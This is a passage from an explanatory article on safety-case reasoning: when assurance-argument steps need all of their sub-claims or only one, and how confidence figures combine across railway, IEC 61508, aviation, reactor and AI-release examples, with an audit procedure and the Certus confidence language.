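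However, the company can choose a different principle for each hazard. For a new train door, it might rely on a code for the hazard that the door opens while the train is moving, and on a comparison with an older door for the hazard that the door traps a passenger. If a new camera controls the door, there may be no code or existing system that covers the hazard that the camera misses a child, so the company would have to estimate that risk explicitly.

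The choice of principle therefore comes below each hazard, and the step that joins the hazards remains conjunctive. This reverses the conclusion drawn from the valve's four figures. Suppose they now describe two hazards. Confidence in the code is 0.95 for the first hazard and 0.60 for the second, while confidence in the comparison is 0.60 for the first and 0.95 for the second. The company can use the code for the first hazard and the comparison for the second. Taking the minimum then gives a combined confidence of 0.95, and adding the doubts gives 0.90. The result would be 0.60 only if the company had to use the same principle for both hazards.

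The Commission also lets companies combine principles for a single hazard, but on stricter terms. If the new door has a faster motor than the older one, the company must show that the new door is still at least as safe. It can compare the door with another existing system or use one of the other two principles. If it can't show equal safety, it must find additional safety measures for the difference. A company that departs from a code must likewise show that its alternative is at least as safe as what the code requires.

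Choosing a principle separately for each hazard could still leave gaps. For instance, a code for door locks might assume a slow motor, while the comparison for trapped passengers covers a fast one. The company must therefore check that it uses the principles consistently, and that its risk assessment covers how the system fits into the whole railway. These details are from the original text of the regulation, which the European Commission amended in 2015.

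### Hardware and software routes in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic safety systems, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It offers two routes for deciding how much redundancy the hardware needs.

Route 1H uses the safe failure fraction, the share of a device's failures that either force the system into a safe state or show up in automatic checks. An article in the trade magazine PTQ (*Q2 2024 Issue*, 2024) gives the example of shut-off valves in series, any of which can stop the flow. To reach safety integrity level 3, the second-highest of four levels, a plant needs three valves if the fraction is below 60% and two if it is 60% or more. Designers have therefore tried to prove that their valves reach 60%, to save the cost of the third valve.

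The fraction can rise without the valve becoming safer. Suppose one design has 50 dangerous, undetected failures for every 50 false closures, so its fraction is 50%. A second design has the same 50 dangerous failures but 75 false closures, so its fraction is 75/125, or 60%. The plant needs only two valves of the second design, although each is as likely as a valve of the first design to stay open when it should close.

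Route 2H replaces the fraction with requirements for a minimum amount of redundancy and adequate failure data from users, according to the summary in O'Reilly's *The 2010 Version of IEC 61508*. The data must also have a confidence level above 90%, according to PTQ.

A company could mix these routes. Suppose two valves provide enough redundancy for Route 2H, and the company has two valves with a safe failure fraction of 50% and very little failure data. It could argue that Route 2H allows two valves and that Route 1H doesn't require data from users. Both statements would be true, but the plant would fail both routes, because Route 1H would require a third valve and Route 2H would require better data.

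For existing software, the standard offers three routes. Broadly, the developers can show that they wrote the software in compliance with the standard, that it is proven in use, or that a later assessment makes up for not having followed the standard. The 2010 edition referred anyone relying on past use to requirements in another part of the standard, but that part covers hardware and complete systems and excludes software. The IEC wrote separate requirements for software in a technical specification, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016).

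That specification covers only levels 1 and 2, so a developer who needs level 3 has one fewer alternative. Here too, the target affects which sub-claims are enough. The IEC also warns that software may have hidden internal states, so it can behave differently under the same recorded conditions of use. A long service record is therefore weaker evidence for software than it looks. The routes may change, because the IEC (2025) put a draft third edition of the standard's software part to a vote that closed in May 2025.

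### Aviation software and permission to mix

Aviation regulators come closest to stating the rule against mixing. *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), recognises DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of compliance. Applicants need not follow the circular, but those who use it must follow it "in all applicable respects" and should satisfy every objective for their software's level of criticality.

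The FAA also lets companies keep using processes based on DO-178B, the previous version, for new software if they meet six conditions. For example, the processes must have no known deficiencies, and the company must have used them before on certified software of at least the same level. The company must also not intend to declare that the new software satisfies DO-178C.

Companies may propose an entirely different approach. *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), from the European aviation regulator EASA, sets three conditions for an alternative. It must meet the relevant requirements, ensure an equivalent level of software safety and have EASA's approval for the product concerned.

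An earlier FAA circular, *Alternatives to RTCA/DO-178B for Software in Airborne Systems and Equipment* (2011), allows an alternative to replace DO-178B completely "or only in part". The applicant should describe the purpose of each objective being replaced and show how the alternative achieves it. The applicant should also explain how the development processes depend on each other, including how errors found in one process get back to the others. The FAA still lists this circular as active.

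These conditions deal with the problem in the valve example, where yearly inspections were enough only because of the failure data. If the valve's regulator followed the FAA's approach, the operator could propose combining the engineers' study with yearly inspections. That would be a third route, and the operator would need a further claim that it is as safe as an accepted one. Suppose confidence in that claim is 0.70, against 0.95 for each of the other two. This is the weakest claim, so taking the minimum gives 0.70 for the route, while summing the doubts gives 0.60.

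The FAA allows a more limited kind of mixing for software that developers build from models. Developers can use simulation, with or without reviews and analyses, to satisfy some objectives that would otherwise require reviews and analyses alone. They should identify those objectives in advance and justify in detail how simulation fully satisfies each one.

A regulator therefore lets developers mix compliance routes in two situations. In the first, the rule offers a separate choice for each hazard, as on the railways, and developers can combine the choices freely as long as they check that the choices are consistent. In the second, developers replace part of a route and must show that nothing is lost. Unless the rule clearly provides for one of these, an assessor should treat each route as indivisible.

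### AI models: lack of capability or adequate safeguards

Some arguments are alternatives even though no rule makes them so. Suppose a developer claims that releasing an AI model won't help attackers cause serious damage through cyberattacks, the kind of misuse behind the incident-response example in Barrett and colleagues' 2025 paper. The developer may argue that the model lacks the necessary skills, or accept that it has them and argue that safeguards, such as monitoring and blocking users, are enough to prevent the damage. Either argument would be enough by itself, because a model that can't help attackers doesn't need the safeguards.

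Barrett and colleagues' claim about taking the model offline within seven days would belong to the safeguards argument. A developer who could show that the model lacked the skills wouldn't need that claim. But the two arguments share several premises.

| Premise | Needed to argue that the model lacks the skills? | Needed to argue that safeguards are enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has correctly identified which attacks would be serious | Yes | Yes |
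| The tested model is the one that users will receive | Yes | Yes |
| Testers tried as hard as real attackers would | Yes | Yes |
| Users can't add the missing skills through further training or extra tools | Yes | No, if the safeguards work against a skilled model |
| Attackers can't get a copy of the model without its safeguards | No | Yes |

Multiplying the doubts about the two complete arguments would ignore this overlap. Suppose confidence is 0.90 that the three shared premises all hold. If they do, confidence is 0.70 that the model lacks the skills and 0.85 that the safeguards are enough, independently of each other. Confidence in the complete arguments is then 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63 and 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765. Multiplying their doubts gives

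1 − 0.37 × 0.235 = 0.913.

This is impossible, because both arguments need the shared premises and confidence in those is only 0.90. The assessor should combine the separate parts first and bring in the shared premises once:

0.90 × (1 − 0.30 × 0.15) = 0.86.

Taking the higher of the two complete arguments' confidence values gives 0.765, which is lower than necessary but safe. The same correction applies to any two compliance routes that share a requirement, such as a hazard list or a measuring instrument.

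A developer can also divide the claim by type of attack, as railway companies do with hazards. The model might lack the skills for one type, while safeguards protect against another. A harder case is a model that gives attackers some help and has safeguards that stop most of them. Neither argument is enough on its own, so the developer needs both, along with an estimate of the damage that could still occur.

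### How rare are alternatives?

Specialists have the impression that finished safety cases contain few alternatives, even though the rules offer many. Bloomfield and colleagues write that, in their experience, conjunction is always the appropriate reading of a decomposition in a positive argument, except in templates. They don't give a count of steps or cases, so the rarity of disjunctive steps has not been measured.

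Their own advice to use conjunctive blocks influences their experience, because people who follow it will produce few disjunctive steps. Counting only the blocks in a diagram would also miss an "or" within the wording of a claim.

A proper count would be difficult. Operators keep many safety cases confidential, and a plain GSN arrow doesn't show whether a goal needs all of its supports, so researchers would have to read the text and classify each step. They would also have to decide whether to count the choices in the rules or the steps in the written argument. Suppose a railway company could choose among three principles for each of 50 hazards and used one for each. Its finished argument may contain no disjunctive steps, even though the rules that applied to it contained 50.

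### Why authors leave them out

The railway example suggests that finished safety cases may contain few alternatives because authors usually choose a route well before they have collected the evidence and completed the case. The European Commission requires a hazard record that refers to the principles the company selected, but it doesn't similarly require a record of those the company rejected. The FAA expects a company to agree on an alternative before using it.

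GSN's choice symbol fits this explanation, because an author who applies a reusable pattern to a real system normally keeps the chosen branch and removes the symbol. A finished case can also keep its unused alternatives, but the author gains little by showing them. In Bloomfield and colleagues' light-bulb template, the branch about the bulb's label stays in the diagram even after the evidence shows that the bulb is an LED, and the software still marks the parent claim as true because one branch is enough.

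Developers also gain little by completing another route, such as an explicit risk estimate. Under the European Commission's regulation, once a suitable code controls a hazard, the risk counts as acceptable and the developer does not have to analyse it further. If codes control every hazard, the developer can even limit hazard identification to checking that the codes are relevant and looking for departures from them.

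In aviation, an alternative approach needs its own plans, a summary of what the developers did and detailed records of the software. The FAA warns that a late proposal may delay the project and that other countries' regulators may not accept an alternative it has approved. Those are good reasons to settle on one route early. Another complete argument also gives assessors more claims to question, and a mistake in it could damage their trust in the rest of the case even if the conclusion didn't depend on that argument.

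A spare route can still be worth paying for while approval is uncertain. Suppose a company's preferred route has a 60% chance of approval, and rejection would cost £10 million in delays. The expected loss is £4 million. A spare route with an independent 60% chance of approval would reduce this to £1.6 million, so preparing one is worth up to £2.4 million. Once the regulator has approved the preferred route, the spare is worth almost nothing as insurance. Companies may therefore have more alternatives in their working papers than in their finished safety cases.

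Some regulators want more than one line of argument, as in the UK nuclear requirement for two legs. Both legs then appear in the finished case, but they aren't alternatives, because both must hold. This helps to explain why finished cases for nuclear software contain few alternatives, but it doesn't explain the same pattern in railways or aviation, where one accepted route can be enough. Strict reliability targets have a similar effect in any industry, because meeting them can require the claims about both of two redundant devices to hold.

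The explanation that companies choose a route early has the most direct support, since regulators ask them to select or agree on one before the work is complete. Cost is a plausible reason for choosing early, but a long list of required documents is only indirect evidence of it. Researchers could learn more by comparing early drafts with finished cases. If alternatives are common in drafts and later disappear, writers are removing them as they make decisions. If drafts also contain few alternatives, cost, strict targets or the writers' training would be a better explanation.

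The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group wants an assurance case to include a history of design decisions and trade-offs, which can record discarded routes. Without this history, an assessor sees only the chosen route. The developer may well have chosen it because its confidence figures looked best, and estimates selected for being the highest are more likely to be too high than too low.

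## Writing and auditing the steps

The arrows in a diagram don't show whether a step needs all of its sub-claims or only one, so the writer has to say which in words, and an auditor has to check that the words fit the plant. This choice is part of the "method of reasoning" that an assurance case must justify under a definition quoted by the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group.

### Conjunction as the default

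The simplest convention is to treat every step as conjunctive unless the writer says otherwise and explains why. If specialists are right that most steps in finished safety cases are conjunctive, writers will have few exceptions to explain.

The two possible mistakes also have different consequences. Suppose a reader treats the reactor's two hazards as alternatives, so that controlling over-pressure (0.98) or isolating leaks (0.92) would be enough. Multiplying the doubts gives a confidence of 0.998, although confidence that the plant does both is only about 0.90, so the mistake hides nearly all of the doubt about a plant that might leak. The opposite mistake, treating the electronic trip and the relief valve as both necessary, lowers confidence in the over-pressure claim from 0.98 to about 0.77. That figure is also badly wrong, but because it is too low, it won't lead anyone to start up a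 dangerous plant.

This default undervalues a real redundancy whenever the writer fails to declare it. An operator could lose approval for a safe plant, or see no point in paying for a second device. Delay can also do harm if an older, more dangerous plant keeps running in the meantime. Writers should be able to override the default with a short written justification, and an auditor who finds an undeclared redundancy should point it out instead of accepting the low figure.

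### What to write for a disjunctive step

A written justification for a disjunctive step should cover five things:

- That one sub-claim is enough, and for exactly which parent claim. Either reactor device is enough for a limit of one failure in 1,000 demands, but not for one in 10,000.
- Why each sub-claim is enough alone. For each device, the writer should assume that the other does nothing from start to finish.
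- What the sub-claims share, such as people, instruments, suppliers, requirements or a location.
- Which side-claims the conclusion needs, and which only affect how much confidence the second sub-claim adds.
- What happens if the operator withdraws one of the sub-claims, including how much confidence remains and what somebody must check again.

For the reactor's over-pressure step, the writer might put:

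> The plant fails to control over-pressure on at most one demand in 1,000. This follows if either the electronic trip or the relief valve meets that limit. The trip is enough alone because it cuts the heater's power before the pressure reaches the vessel's limit, even if the valve stays shut. The valve is enough alone because it can vent all the steam that the heater produces at full power, even if the trip never acts. The same team maintains both devices, and the tests of both relied on one pressure gauge. The conclusion requires only that neither device stops the other from working. Independence affects only the credit for having a second device. If the operator withdraws the claim about the trip, confidence in this step falls to 0.85, and the operator must recheck the gauge and the maintenance records before relying on the valve alone.

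Listing the shared factors takes the most work. Hobbs and colleagues, whose program searches for such factors, label each item of evidence with the people who produced and approved it, the equipment they used, the dates of submission and approval, and the number of pages. They found entering these details by hand tedious and suggest collecting them from the system that stores the documents. They warn that a reviewer could fool the program by leaving a report unread for two days before approving it.

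Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, put a diamond labelled "at least one" on the link between a claim and two items of evidence, meaning that either item or both may apply. GSN's current standard reserves the diamond for reusable templates, so a writer who uses it in a finished argument should explain it in a note. The diamond also doesn't show why one item is enough, so it can't replace the written justification.

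### Recording a discarded route

Writers should record a discarded route in the history of design decisions and remove it from the live argument. If it stays in the argument as a branch of a disjunctive step, a reader or software tool may count it as support. The history entry should describe the route and give the date, the operator's confidence in it at the time and the reason for dropping it. It should also list any evidence that bears on the remaining claims.

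Suppose the operator tried to justify the relief valve with ten years of failure data, then dropped this argument because three years of records were missing. If the other seven years show that the valve stuck twice, those two events still count against the valve, and the operator has to explain them in any new argument.

Old routes could be treated the way Bloomfield and colleagues treat old doubts. Once developers have changed a case to deal with a doubt, they can mark the doubt as "addressed", and the software then treats it as a comment that readers can show or hide. Bloomfield and colleagues advise also describing the original problem and its solution, because the doubt may make little sense beside the revised argument.

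The auditor can also use a complete history to see how many routes the operator compared, which affects how much to trust the confidence figure for the chosen route.

### The audit procedure

An auditor can work through a safety case in this order:

1. Classify each step before reading the writer's label, by supposing each sub-claim false in turn and asking whether the parent claim still follows.
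2. Compare the result with the type that the writer declared and with the rule in the calculation.
3. Check that the side-claims are complete and attached to the right part of the argument.
4. Recompute the confidence in the parent claim.
5. In each disjunctive step, remove the best alternative and see what remains.
6. Look for a failed requirement that the writer has relabelled as one of several alternatives.

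A step's label can disagree with its calculation. Hobbs and colleagues use noisy-OR for some steps and its counterpart, noisy-AND, for others. Noisy-AND also gives each sub-claim a link strength, and at any strength below 1 the parent claim can still hold if that sub-claim is false. At a strength of 0.8, a sub-claim with zero confidence leaves the parent with a fifth of the confidence it would have if the sub-claim were certain. If the text describes a sub-claim as necessary, the auditor should expect a strength of 1.

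To find missing side-claims, the auditor can look for what Goodenough and colleagues call "undercutting defeaters", conditions under which a parent claim may be false even though everything offered in its support is true. For example, if the claims about the trip and the valve cover only normal running but the over-pressure claim also covers start-up, both sub-claims could be true while the over-pressure claim is false.

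Goodenough and colleagues measure confidence by counting how many of the identified reasons for doubt the developers have eliminated. When two sub-claims share a reason for doubt, it counts only once towards the parent claim. An auditor can count shared reasons this way without adopting the measure. If there are four reasons to doubt the trip and three to doubt the valve, and a faulty gauge appears on both lists, there are six separate reasons. The shared one deserves attention first because it could defeat both devices.

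Removing the best alternative shows whether the others can do the job alone. Without the trip, the reactor has to rely on the valve. The auditor then rereads the valve's calculations and may find that they depend on the heater shutting down within ten seconds. In that case the valve needs the trip and isn't an alternative to it. The auditor removes the best alternative because the writer has had the least reason to examine the others.

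### Failed requirements that turn into alternatives

Suppose a test shows that the plant often fails to isolate leaks, and confidence in the claim that it isolates them automatically drops from 0.92 to 0.30. Since the top claim needs this one to hold, confidence in the argument for the top claim can be no higher than 0.30. The operator then redraws the case with a new claim, "the plant deals with leaks", which rests on either automatic isolation (0.30) or regular patrols by staff (0.90). Taking the maximum gives the new claim 0.90, so the bad test result appears to matter little.

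If staff pass the vessel only every four hours, much of its contents could escape before anyone notices, even though the patrols may well find 90% of leaks. The 0.90 is confidence that patrols find leaks, but the parent claim needs them to stop leaks in time. The step is still conjunctive in practice, because the reactor needs working isolation.

Goodenough and colleagues discuss a system that sometimes fails at low temperatures. In their view, the developers can only fix the system or narrow the claim to exclude use below freezing. Relabelling the requirement does neither, since the plant is unchanged and the operator still claims that it is safe.

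The auditor can look for this by comparing versions of the case and noting any "or" added after a bad result. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group wants each version under configuration control, meaning readers can identify it and tell it apart from obsolete ones. The step may now be disjunctive if the plant itself has changed, for example because the operator responded to the failed test by installing a second isolation valve that can stop the whole leak.

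### The whole reactor case

The next table shows the confidence in the reactor case, calculated by treating independence as an ordinary side-claim that the lower step needs. The calculation assumes that the trip and the valve don't obstruct each other.

| Claim | Minimum and maximum | If the claims are independent | With unknown dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trip or the valve controls over-pressure | max(0.90, 0.85) = 0.90 | 1 − 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.985 | At least 0.90 |
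| The same, and the two devices are independent | min(0.90, 0.95) = 0.90 | 0.985 × 0.95 = 0.936 | At least 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 |
| The reactor is acceptably safe | min(0.90, 0.92, 0.90) = 0.90 | 0.936 × 0.92 × 0.90 = 0.775 | At least 0.85 − 0.08 − 0.10 = 0.67 |

The 0.775 and the 0.67 are a little too low, because independence affects only the gain from the second device. Correcting for this raises them to 0.81 and 0.72.

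The table below compares these results with two other versions of the case. In the first, a reader wrongly treats both devices as necessary. That reader would see no use for the independence claim and might delete it, which would remove one source of doubt but wouldn't make up for the mistake. In the second, the operator has withdrawn the claim about the trip.

| Version of the reactor case | Minimum and maximum | Products | Lowest possible |
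|---|---|---|---|
| One device is enough, and independence affects only the gain from the second | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| One device is enough, and independence is necessary | 0.90 | 0.775 | 0.67 |
| Both devices are necessary, and the independence claim is missing | 0.85 | 0.633 | 0.57 |
| The operator has withdrawn the trip claim, leaving only the valve | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

The minimum and maximum give 0.85 for both of the last two versions. An auditor who saw only that figure couldn't tell whether the plant had two good devices and a badly drawn argument or had lost its better device.

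### Which differences should change a decision

Suppose the operator may start the reactor only if confidence in the top claim is at least 0.80. With the correct structure, the rules give 0.72, 0.81 and 0.90, so whether the reactor may start depends on which rule is used. The results differ because nobody has established how the doubts are related. The auditor should ask about that before anyone decides. For instance, the auditor could ask whether the engineers who wrote the hazard list also designed the leak isolation, and whether one misunderstanding could have caused errors in both.

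If the required confidence were 0.70, all three figures would meet it and the operator could postpone the question. If it were 0.95, none would meet it, and the operator would need better evidence whatever the answer.

The values 0.775 and 0.81 also fall on either side of the 0.80 limit, but they differ because of how the auditor enters independence in the calculation. The auditor should correct the calculation, which requires no new evidence. Even so, 0.81 is too close to the limit to settle the matter when every input is a judgement. Hobbs and colleagues make a similar point about software that combines several rough estimates into 73.3662625%, when "about 75%" would be more honest.

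The wrong structure, which gives 0.633 instead of 0.81, should be corrected whatever the limit is, because it also misleads the operator about what to improve next. Suppose the operator can raise confidence in only one claim, by 0.05. With the correct structure, improving the hazard list raises the product from 0.81 to 0.86, while improving the valve adds less than 0.01. With the wrong structure, either improvement raises the product from 0.63 to about 0.67, so the two look equally worthwhile.

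The wrong structure makes the reactor look safer without a relief valve, because deleting the valve claim raises the product from 0.633 to 0.745. An auditor who sees confidence rise when a backup is removed should check whether the step is really disjunctive.

### When a sub-claim turns out to be false

Confidence figures describe claims that may be true. Sometimes an auditor learns that a sub-claim is definitely false, and the type of step then decides how far the damage spreads. Bloomfield and colleagues' rules give these results:

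| What the auditor finds | Parent claim in a conjunctive step | Parent claim in a disjunctive step |
|---|---|---|
| One sub-claim is false, and everything else is true | Unsupported | True |
| One sub-claim is unsupported, and everything else is true | Unsupported | True |
| Every sub-claim is false | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| A necessary side-claim is false | Unsupported | Unsupported |

If a bench test shows that the relief valve sticks, the valve claim is false, because under these rules evidence that strongly contradicts a claim makes it false. The over-pressure claim is still true because of the trip, so the claims above it don't change. If a test showed instead that the plant doesn't isolate leaks, the top claim would become unsupported, however good the rest of the case was.

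Even if both devices failed their tests, the over-pressure claim would only be unsupported, not shown to be false, because something else might still control the pressure. An author who wants to conclude that the plant does not control over-pressure has to argue for that directly. Bloomfield and colleagues provide an "exact defeater" for this purpose. It is worded as the negation of the claim it attacks, so if it is true, that claim is false.

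When an alternative fails, the rules can leave the parent claim marked "true" even though confidence in it has fallen. After the valve fails its test, confidence in the over-pressure claim falls from 0.98 to 0.90. It could fall further if the valve stuck because of poor maintenance, since the same team maintains the trip. The auditor should therefore recompute the confidence and re-examine the remaining alternative whenever one fails.

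An auditor's doubts affect the argument in much the same way. In Assurance 2.0, the auditor records each doubt as a defeater that points to one part of the diagram. A defeater that points to a claim makes that claim unsupported until somebody refutes the defeater. If it points to the reasoning in a step, the parent claim becomes unsupported. A doubt about the valve's spring belongs on the valve claim, where the trip can compensate for it. A doubt about whether either device could cope with a sudden surge belongs on the step. If the auditor attached that doubt to the valve claim instead, the over-pressure claim would still count as true.

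When Bloomfield and colleagues published these rules in 2024, their software did not yet handle false claims, so auditors had to apply the rules for those by hand. Bloomfield and colleagues note that GSN leaves the effects of a challenge to expert judgement. An auditor using GSN should therefore write down which parent claims each challenge affects.

### What practitioners do

Most of the audit procedure requires judgement about the argument and very little arithmetic. That would probably suit safety case assessors, judging by the interviews in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024). The 19 interviewees had worked on real assurance cases in industries including cars, aviation, defence, rail and nuclear power, and had an average of 16 years' experience in assurance. Thirteen were in North America, four in the UK and two elsewhere in Europe.

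All 19 participants used some form of review to gain confidence in a case. Twelve had used defeaters and nine checklists. Only five described checking at each step whether the premises supported the conclusion, and an audit of "and" and "or" has to begin with that check. One participant warned that examining every step of a large case can take a lot of labour, and Diemert and colleagues mention an industrial case with about 500 nodes. Treating conjunction as the default would help, since an auditor short of time could start with the steps declared as exceptions.

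Thirteen participants had a negative opinion of methods that calculate confidence numerically, and one had a positive opinion. The others had no opinion or gave unclear answers. Some participants distrusted the methods or thought a number lost too much detail. Others worried about choosing the inputs or defending the result to a regulator. One thought engineers would struggle to answer a regulator who asked how they had proved a figure of 86%. Another pointed out that two assessors might enter completely different numbers, and asked which of them people should trust.

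Only two of the 19 had used a numerical method on a real system. One was the person with the positive opinion, and the other's opinion was unclear. At least 11 of the 13 critics knew about such methods but had never used one on a real system. Their objections are reasonable and similar to those of the researchers who tested the methods, but most are not reports of a method failing in use.

Sixteen participants thought that assessing confidence should be mandatory or at least recommended, and 17 had seen it benefit a project. One said that looking for reasons to doubt a safety case had uncovered about 25 problems that earlier versions had missed, around 12 of which were hard to fix. But only six had used the results of an assessment to help decide whether to deploy a system. Participants more often used them to communicate with decision-makers.

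Diemert and colleagues recruited the participants through their own professional networks, so the percentages may not hold for the whole profession. Because the questions were open-ended, a participant who didn't mention examining each step may still do it. The study is better evidence of practitioners' concerns than of how common each practice is.

### Certus: writing the rule at each step

*Certus* (Diemert and Weber, 2025) proposes a small computer language for describing confidence, which is meant to meet some of these objections. Users choose terms such as "low", "high" or "very high" instead of exact numbers. Each term stands for a fuzzy set, which is a range with blurred edges. In one example, values from 0.6 to 0.8 count fully as "high", and values down to 0.5 or up to 0.9 count partly. Other researchers have used 0.95 for "high", so a project that adopts such terms needs to publish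 its own scale.

In Certus, the author writes a rule for combining sub-claims at each step instead of relying on a single built-in formula. The rule is usually a list of cases that the program checks in order. It can use "and", "or", the minimum or the maximum, and the cases must cover every combination of inputs. Authors can also name a rule and reuse it. For the reactor's lower step, the author could give the over-pressure claim the higher of the two devices' grades. For the upper step, the parent claim would take the lowest grade beneath it. An auditor could then compare each rule with the text and spot a maximum on a step where every sub-claim must hold.

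Diemert and Weber applied Certus to part of a safety case for adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. One parent claim depends on two sub-claims: that the system behaves well within its known scope, and that it has no unknown interactions with the rest of the car. If confidence in the second sub-claim is at least "high", the parent gets the same confidence grade as the first. Otherwise it gets the lower of the two grades. Diemert and Weber's reason is that, once engineers have reasonably ruled out unknown interactions, the parent claim depends on how the system behaves within its known scope.

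That rule can be too generous. If the first sub-claim is graded "very high" and the second "high", the parent gets "very high". But if the parent needs both sub-claims and the grades stand for probabilities, its confidence can't be greater than that of the weaker one. An auditor can find this problem by reading the rule, which is written out beside the step. It would be much harder to notice if the method hid the choice inside numerical weights.

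Certus doesn't prevent such mistakes. Before calculating, the program checks that the rules handle defeaters sensibly, but not whether a step needs "and" or "or". Its built-in FUSE rule gives each grade a score from 0 to 6 and takes the average, rounded down. In a conjunctive step, one sub-claim at "certain" and another at "zero" would produce "medium", although the parent claim has lost its support. Authors can also assign a grade directly to a higher claim, which makes the program ignore everything beneath that claim. Diemert and Weber discourage this but allow it for large arguments, and an auditor should look for grades assigned this way.

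The 2025 paper tests Certus only on that small example and calls for studies of whether people can use it and trust the results. Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, adds a formal definition of the language, a ready-made minimum rule, a case study and a ten-step method for using it. The writer sets the rules for combining claims in step one, sets the criteria for deployment in step three and assesses the evidence in step six. The writer therefore has to choose between "all" and "any" before knowing which would give the better result, and an auditor can check the dates to see whether the steps were done in that order.
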